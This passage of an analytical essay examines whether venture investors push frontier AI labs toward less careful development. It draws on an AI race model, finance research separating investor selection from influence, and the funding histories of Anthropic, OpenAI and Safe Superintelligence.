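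These results fit poorly with the claim that outside investors make labs careless, because Google needs outside investors least of the four companies. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was older than the two models that withstood the attacks. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports that the US government had recently pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to limit access to their new models. That pressure gave both companies a strong reason to tighten their safeguards. The results also cover only resistance to attackers, which is one part of safety.

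### Safe Superintelligence

The index covers companies that have released highly capable models, so it leaves out Safe Superintelligence. When Ilya Sutskever and two co-founders announced the company in June 2024, they promised that superintelligence would be its only product and said its business model would keep the work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

Venture firms then supplied most of the lab's money, though it had nothing to sell. This is good evidence that venture investors will sometimes fund a lab that releases nothing for years. This funding also fits their interest in a few enormous successes, since a fund betting on superintelligence may not care about sales in the meantime. Such patient investors might still be very willing to take risks once the system is ready.

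Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that staying out of the market spared his company some difficult trade-offs. He added that the plan might change, partly because people could benefit from seeing powerful AI at work before superintelligence arrives. An early product would therefore not prove that investors had demanded one. Until the company releases a product, outsiders have no model to test and few ways to judge whether it is using its freedom to be careful.

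### A race with no investors

Competition could make labs neglect safety even if none of them had investors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to create the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest-scoring team wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

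Three other numbers determine what the teams do:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- μ is the top of the range from which each team's capability is drawn at random. When μ is large, ability usually decides the race and cutting precautions helps little.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* are both 1, neither team knows anyone's capability, and both start with safety at 0.9. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. Winning is worth 0.9 to it on average and losing is worth nothing, so the higher chance of winning is worth 0.009. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and a disaster is now one point more likely in those cases, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the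 team benefits from cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

Both teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. In general, for each unit of safety given up, the gain is *se*/μ and the loss is 1/*n*. They are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, the teams take full precautions.

| Chance of disaster when μ = 1 | Two teams | Five teams |
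|---|---|---|
| A rival's success is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| A rival's success is worth half as much as one's own (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |

More information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In the two-team case with *e* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and stays at 67% if all capabilities are public. When they are public, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that is barely ahead takes few precautions.

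The model shows that ordinary competition is enough to produce the behaviour that critics blame on venture capital. Its percentages are not forecasts for real labs, because it has only one finishing line, no regulator and no small accidents that the teams could learn from.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with people that suggests the same. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more money immediately, but added to a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early unsafe choices helped explain participants' decisions, so a taste for risk was not the whole explanation. A two-person game leaves out most of the influences on a lab's decisions, including colleagues,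 customers and the law.

### What could investors add to the race?

Investors could make a race worse by funding more competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with no information, going from three equal teams to four raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 75% when μ and *e* are 1. Venture firms helped start Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. However, a new lab adds this much pressure only if the others think it could win.

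The effect of giving each competitor more money is less certain. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a newer model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which companies divide their resources between speed and safety. Each company spends a larger share on speed when there are more companies. But when there are only a few, extra resources can improve safety because they can spend more on both.

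Which lab gets the money also matters. Suppose everyone's capabilities are public, *e* is 1, and the leading lab is ahead by 0.6, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6. If investors who own none of the leading lab fund the second lab until the lead shrinks to 0.2, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2.

A larger prize need not change anything in this model. If success becomes twice as valuable to every team, whoever achieves it, a disaster also destroys twice as much, and the teams choose the same precautions. The danger grows when the gap between the winner's reward and the losers' widens, which raises *e*. An investor with shares in only one lab has a strong reason to mind if it loses, but an investor with shares in several has less, because a win for one lab makes up for some of the losses at another. Amazon, for example, has backed both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might prefer that both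 slow down, if it could persuade them.

These effects on rivals seriously weaken any comparison of labs by funding. Suppose venture money leads one lab to cut its testing from eight weeks to six, and Google then makes the same cut to keep up. Anyone comparing the two labs would find equal testing times and conclude that venture money made no difference, although it had shortened testing at both.

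## Do investors change labs, or pick labs that already suit them?

Investors and founders choose each other, so comparing labs by their funding would be misleading even if the labs never reacted to one another. If venture firms like founders who are in a hurry, the labs they back will look careless from the start.

Suppose there are 20 new labs. Ten are careful and test each model for ten weeks, and ten are hasty and test for four. Venture firms back eight of the hasty labs and two of the careful ones, and the rest find money elsewhere. Venture-backed labs test for 5.2 weeks on average and the others for 8.8. No lab has changed its testing, so the 3.6-week gap comes entirely from selection.

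If the investors then persuade every lab they back to cut a week, the gap grows to 4.6 weeks, only one of which is due to their influence.

Selection can also hide influence. Suppose venture firms prefer careful labs, so they back eight careful labs and two hasty ones, and again persuade each to cut a week of testing. The labs they back then test for 7.8 weeks on average, compared with 5.2 weeks for the others. Venture-backed labs therefore seem more cautious, even though their investors made each of them less careful. Similarly, Anthropic's first place in the 2026 safety index doesn't rule out that its investors have made it less careful than it would otherwise be.

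The public could still suffer if investors only selected labs and never influenced them. In the first example, if the ten labs without venture money closed, the industry's average testing time would fall from 7 weeks to 5.2. Taking away investors' votes would not prevent this, because the careful labs would still need another source of money.

### Founders choose too

Ebrahimian and Zhang describe venture funding as a two-sided matching process, unlike the trading of listed shares. Popular founders can turn investors down, and OpenAI's did so before the company had any shares to sell. In 2017 its founders considered setting up a for-profit company in which Elon Musk, one of its main donors, would hold a majority. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, Musk would have appointed four members of a 12-person board, and three other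 founders would have appointed one each. The other founders refused, saying that he could end up with sole control of AGI.

By October 2024 OpenAI could ask its investors for favours. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* reports that it wanted them not to fund its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) lists Altimeter, Fidelity and MGX among the investors in that round. The request had limited effect in the long run, as all three later helped lead rounds at Anthropic.

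Labs and investors choose each other, which makes even a direct request from an investor harder to interpret. A chief executive who wants to move fast can pick an impatient investor and then cite that investor's demands when staff object.

### How finance researchers separate the two

Companies backed by more experienced venture investors are more likely to go public. Those investors may help companies more effectively, or they may get to invest in better companies. *How Smart Is Smart Money?* (Sørensen, 2007) separates the two explanations with a mathematical model of who invests in whom.

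The model relies on the fact that a match depends on who else is in the market. Suppose two equally promising startups look for money, one where experienced investors are plentiful and the other where they are scarce. The first gets an experienced investor and the second gets a novice. Their investors differ for a reason unrelated to the startups' quality, so a later difference in the startups' success is evidence that the investors influenced it.

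Sørensen found that both effects mattered, but that selection, which he calls sorting, was almost twice as important as influence. For example, if companies backed by experienced investors were 9 percentage points more likely to go public, selection would explain nearly 6 of those points. He assumes that the other investors and startups in a market affect a company only by changing which investor it matches with. That assumption could be wrong if having many experienced investors in a market also made it easier for every startup there to go public.

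In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend used new direct flights to study changes in how much attention investors gave to companies they had already chosen. This meant they didn't have to model how investors and companies match. Until 1988, for instance, an investor near Boston had to change planes in Chicago to visit Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City. Then Delta introduced a direct flight, which made visits much easier while the company and its investor stayed the same.

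The study covered 22,986 American companies between 1977 and 2006. New routes cut the round trip between investor and company by about two hours for 1,131 pairs. Companies with shorter trips produced 3.1% more patents than other companies over the same years, and each patent received 5.8% more citations. Their chance of going public in a given year rose by about 1 percentage point.

An airline might add a route because a city is booming, and the boom would help local companies even without the route. Bernstein and colleagues therefore allowed for local changes in both the company's city and the investor's. The results also held for routes created by airline mergers or new hubs. The effect came mainly from lead investors, who usually do most of the supervising.

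The researchers could not observe the visits, so they surveyed 306 venture investors. Of these, 86% agreed that direct flights increase the time investors spend at companies. Only about one in seven of the people they contacted replied, and all were graduates of three universities.

Replacing a founder is a much stronger intervention than a visit. Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied 11,929 venture-backed companies founded between 1995 and 2008, about 15% of which replaced at least one founder. The companies that replaced a founder did worse than the rest. Replacement may have harmed them, or investors may replace founders mostly at companies that are already in trouble.

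Suppose struggling companies have a 10% chance of success, and replacing the founder with a new chief executive raises it to 20%. Healthy companies keep their founders and have a 30% chance. Companies that replaced their founders would then succeed less often than those that kept them, even though replacement had doubled their chances.

To get around this problem, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop people from leaving to work for a rival. When a state enforced these agreements more strictly, investors found it harder to hire outside executives and replaced fewer founders, and they replaced more when a state relaxed enforcement. Using only the replacements that these legal changes explained, Ewens and Marx found that a new executive made the company more likely to go public or have an attractive sale. The benefit seemed larger when the old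 founder left the company entirely.

This method has a weakness too, because non-compete laws also affect how easily a startup can hire engineers or lose them to competitors. Still, the result reversed once the researchers accounted for selection, which is a strong reason to distrust simple comparisons between labs.

The three studies show that venture investors can change the companies they back, which makes the critics' claim more plausible. But the studies counted patents, citations, stock market listings and sales, and didn't measure safety. An investor who helps a company go public sooner might make its products safer, more dangerous or neither. Most of the companies studied were also far smaller than today's frontier labs and probably gave their investors more power.

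### Anthropic chose backers who worried about AI

Anthropic's founders had views on safety before they had any investors. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it wasn't focused enough on safety. Jaan Tallinn contacted Dario Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving, and later led Anthropic's first funding round. Amodei said at the time that Anthropic expected to focus on research in the near term.

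Tallinn's investment in Anthropic looks like a case of an investor choosing a lab for its caution. He told Semafor that he invested "to displace money that doesn't care", but he also worried that helping to create Anthropic would add another competitor to the race. If venture firms would have funded Anthropic anyway, his money mainly gave the founders a more sympathetic backer. Otherwise, it helped add another lab to the race.

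Tallinn's experience also shows how little influence a lead investor can have. He chose not to take a board seat and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who shared his concerns. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Anthropic didn't sign it, and a co-founder said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn concluded that his plan had failed, though he still thought Anthropic was the most safety-conscious lab and said it had delayed its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns.

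A lab may listen more readily to an investor who wants faster growth than to one who wants a pause, because customers, rivals and the lab's own staff often push it toward growth too. So Tallinn's failure is only weak evidence that commercial investors would also fail.

The order of Anthropic's later changes doesn't fit a simple story of investor influence. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, two months before it announced its first round led by a venture firm. In September 2023, four months after that round, it made its promise to pause training, so its new investors did not prevent a strict promise. They may have approved of it, or expected Anthropic to drop it if it became expensive.

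When Anthropic dropped the promise in 2026, its founders might have changed their minds without pressure from investors. Even a founder who owned every share might have seen little point in pausing alone.

### OpenAI's strategy came before its investors

OpenAI's early emails show what its founders wanted before the company had shareholders. OpenAI (2024) published many of them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while Musk was suing the company, so it had a reason to choose emails that helped its case.

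In early 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought that good ideas mattered more than huge computing clusters. By June 2017 he was telling colleagues that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. A month later, he wrote that OpenAI needed to have the best AI results every year and to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. He expected this to require a lot of capital. Nine days later, Greg Brockman proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company starting in 2018.

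So the founders had chosen to compete at the frontier before anyone owned shares in OpenAI. Competing there required far more money than the company could easily get from donors. OpenAI (2024) says in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it had raised $137 million in cash donations, but by 2019 thought it would need about $10 billion to build AGI. Brockman had reported in January 2018 that wealthy people were willing to donate but had a "very large appetite for investments".

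The founders' own finances may have mattered too. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of financial returns within two or three years had driven their decisions in the negotiations, and they called this attitude wrong. Brockman's diary, which became evidence in Musk's lawsuit, included the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Fortune, 2026).

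A jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026). The diary is still just as useful as evidence of motive. It suggests that at least one founder wanted a large return for himself before venture investors could have led him to want one.

Investors had a clearer effect on OpenAI's second change of structure. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reports that OpenAI would have to repay the $6.6 billion from its October 2024 round with 9% interest, a total of about $7.8 billion, if it missed its investors' two-year deadline for restructuring. OpenAI said that investors putting in this much money needed conventional shares.

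The non-profit kept its power over OpenAI's board, although investors might have wanted its control to end. A lawyer told Transformer that ending it would make OpenAI much more valuable to them. SoftBank still paid in full, making its final payment on December 26, two months after the restructuring (SoftBank, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025). According to Verdict (2025), SoftBank had required a restructuring that would allow OpenAI to list eventually, which OpenAI could do without removing the non-profit.

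Investors' money mattered both times OpenAI restructured. In 2019 it did so to fund a strategy it already had, and it designed the cap on profits itself, but in 2025 it removed the cap under terms that investors had negotiated.

### Adjusting before anyone asks

A lab can also change its conduct to attract future investors. OpenAI says that by 2020 it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more capital, "so we built our first product". No investor needed to demand a product, because OpenAI's leaders could work out what the next investors would want.

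A lab may change its practices to attract investors before they invest. Researchers could easily mistake this anticipatory adjustment for selection. Suppose a lab tests its models for eight weeks, then cuts this to six in January because it plans to approach venture firms in June and wants to show them faster progress. A researcher who compares the months just before and after the investment will find six weeks of testing in both, and will conclude that the investors picked a lab that was already fast. But the lab would still have been testing for eight weeks if it had not wanted their money.

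OpenAI's account is good evidence that the search for capital changed what the company did, but it doesn't show that OpenAI became less safe. OpenAI says that selling a product taught it how different safety in the real world was from what it had expected in the lab. OpenAI also gave this account while arguing for another restructuring, so it had a reason to emphasise its dependence on investors.

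A lab could also become more careful because of the investors it expects to have later. If executives think future shareholders will worry about lawsuits, they may improve the lab's testing before it goes public.

| | Selection | Influence | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lab seeks money | It already behaves as the investor likes | It behaves differently | It behaves differently |
| While it prepares to raise money | No change | No change | It changes |
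| After the investor arrives | No change | It changes | Little further change |
| Internal documents | Founders chose the plan for their own reasons | An investor asks for the change | Executives discuss what investors will want |

More than one explanation can apply to the same lab. OpenAI's founders chose an expensive strategy, then built a product to attract investors, and later accepted those investors' terms.

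### Tests that could settle the matter

Lawsuits and stock market listings can make a lab's internal documents public. Musk's lawsuit has already revealed more about OpenAI's early motives than years of public statements did, but the revelations mostly concern ownership and control. The most useful documents for studying investors' effect on safety would be two versions of a release plan, one from before a meeting with investors and one from after. Board minutes could show who asked for a change, and investor agreements could show whether investors had a right to ask.

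Researchers should also look at drafts of the presentations that labs give to investors. If executives promised a release date that the safety team had not accepted, that would be evidence that they were anticipating what investors wanted. Finding no written demand from an investor would prove much less, because investors can make demands by phone and executives can guess what they want.

Anthropic's funding changed suddenly in November 2022, when FTX, its largest investor, collapsed for reasons unrelated to AI. Anthropic lost a backer that might have invested again, and it turned to commercial investors the following year. In principle, researchers could compare its testing and release plans before and after the collapse.

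OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. If Anthropic became more eager to sell a product that winter, it could have been reacting to a new rival or to the loss of FTX's money. Anthropic's internal plans from those 19 days would help to separate the two explanations.

Anthropic created a board seat for its investors in the May 2023 round, so researchers could compare its safety decisions before and after. But it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose directors at the same time, and the two changes might have had opposite effects.

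Microsoft held a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board from soon after the November 2023 crisis until July 2024. OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o during that period and its tests of o3 afterwards. The seat therefore can't be the whole explanation for short tests, but two releases are far too few to show whether it had any effect.

The methods from finance research would not work well on the frontier labs themselves. There are too few labs, and many of their investors already work nearby, so new flights would change little. Ewens and Marx's study could not be repeated in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, because the state has long refused to enforce most non-compete agreements.

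Researchers could instead study the hundreds of smaller companies that sell AI products. *Clean Energy Innovation and the Influence of Venture Capitalists' Social Capital* (Fust, 2020) applies Sørensen's model to clean energy startups. A similar study of companies that make AI medical devices could measure safety by product recalls, but it would have to adjust for the number of hospitals using each device.

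Investors and executives may not admit in interviews that they put speed before safety. Bernstein and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they surveyed investors, who might not want to admit neglecting distant companies. They kept the survey anonymous and asked investors what other investors do before asking about their own habits. Researchers could do the same with lab staff, and could interview founders and investors separately to see whether their accounts of a decision match. They should include investors who turned a lab down and those whom a lab rejected, because successful matches show only part of how the two sides choose.

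An experiment could measure investors' preferences more directly. Researchers could show venture investors descriptions of invented labs that were identical except that some promised to delay a release if a safety test failed. If investors were less willing to meet those labs, that would be evidence that they select against caution. Researchers could also show founders descriptions of invented investors, some of whom wanted a say over release dates, to test whether founders avoid such investors.
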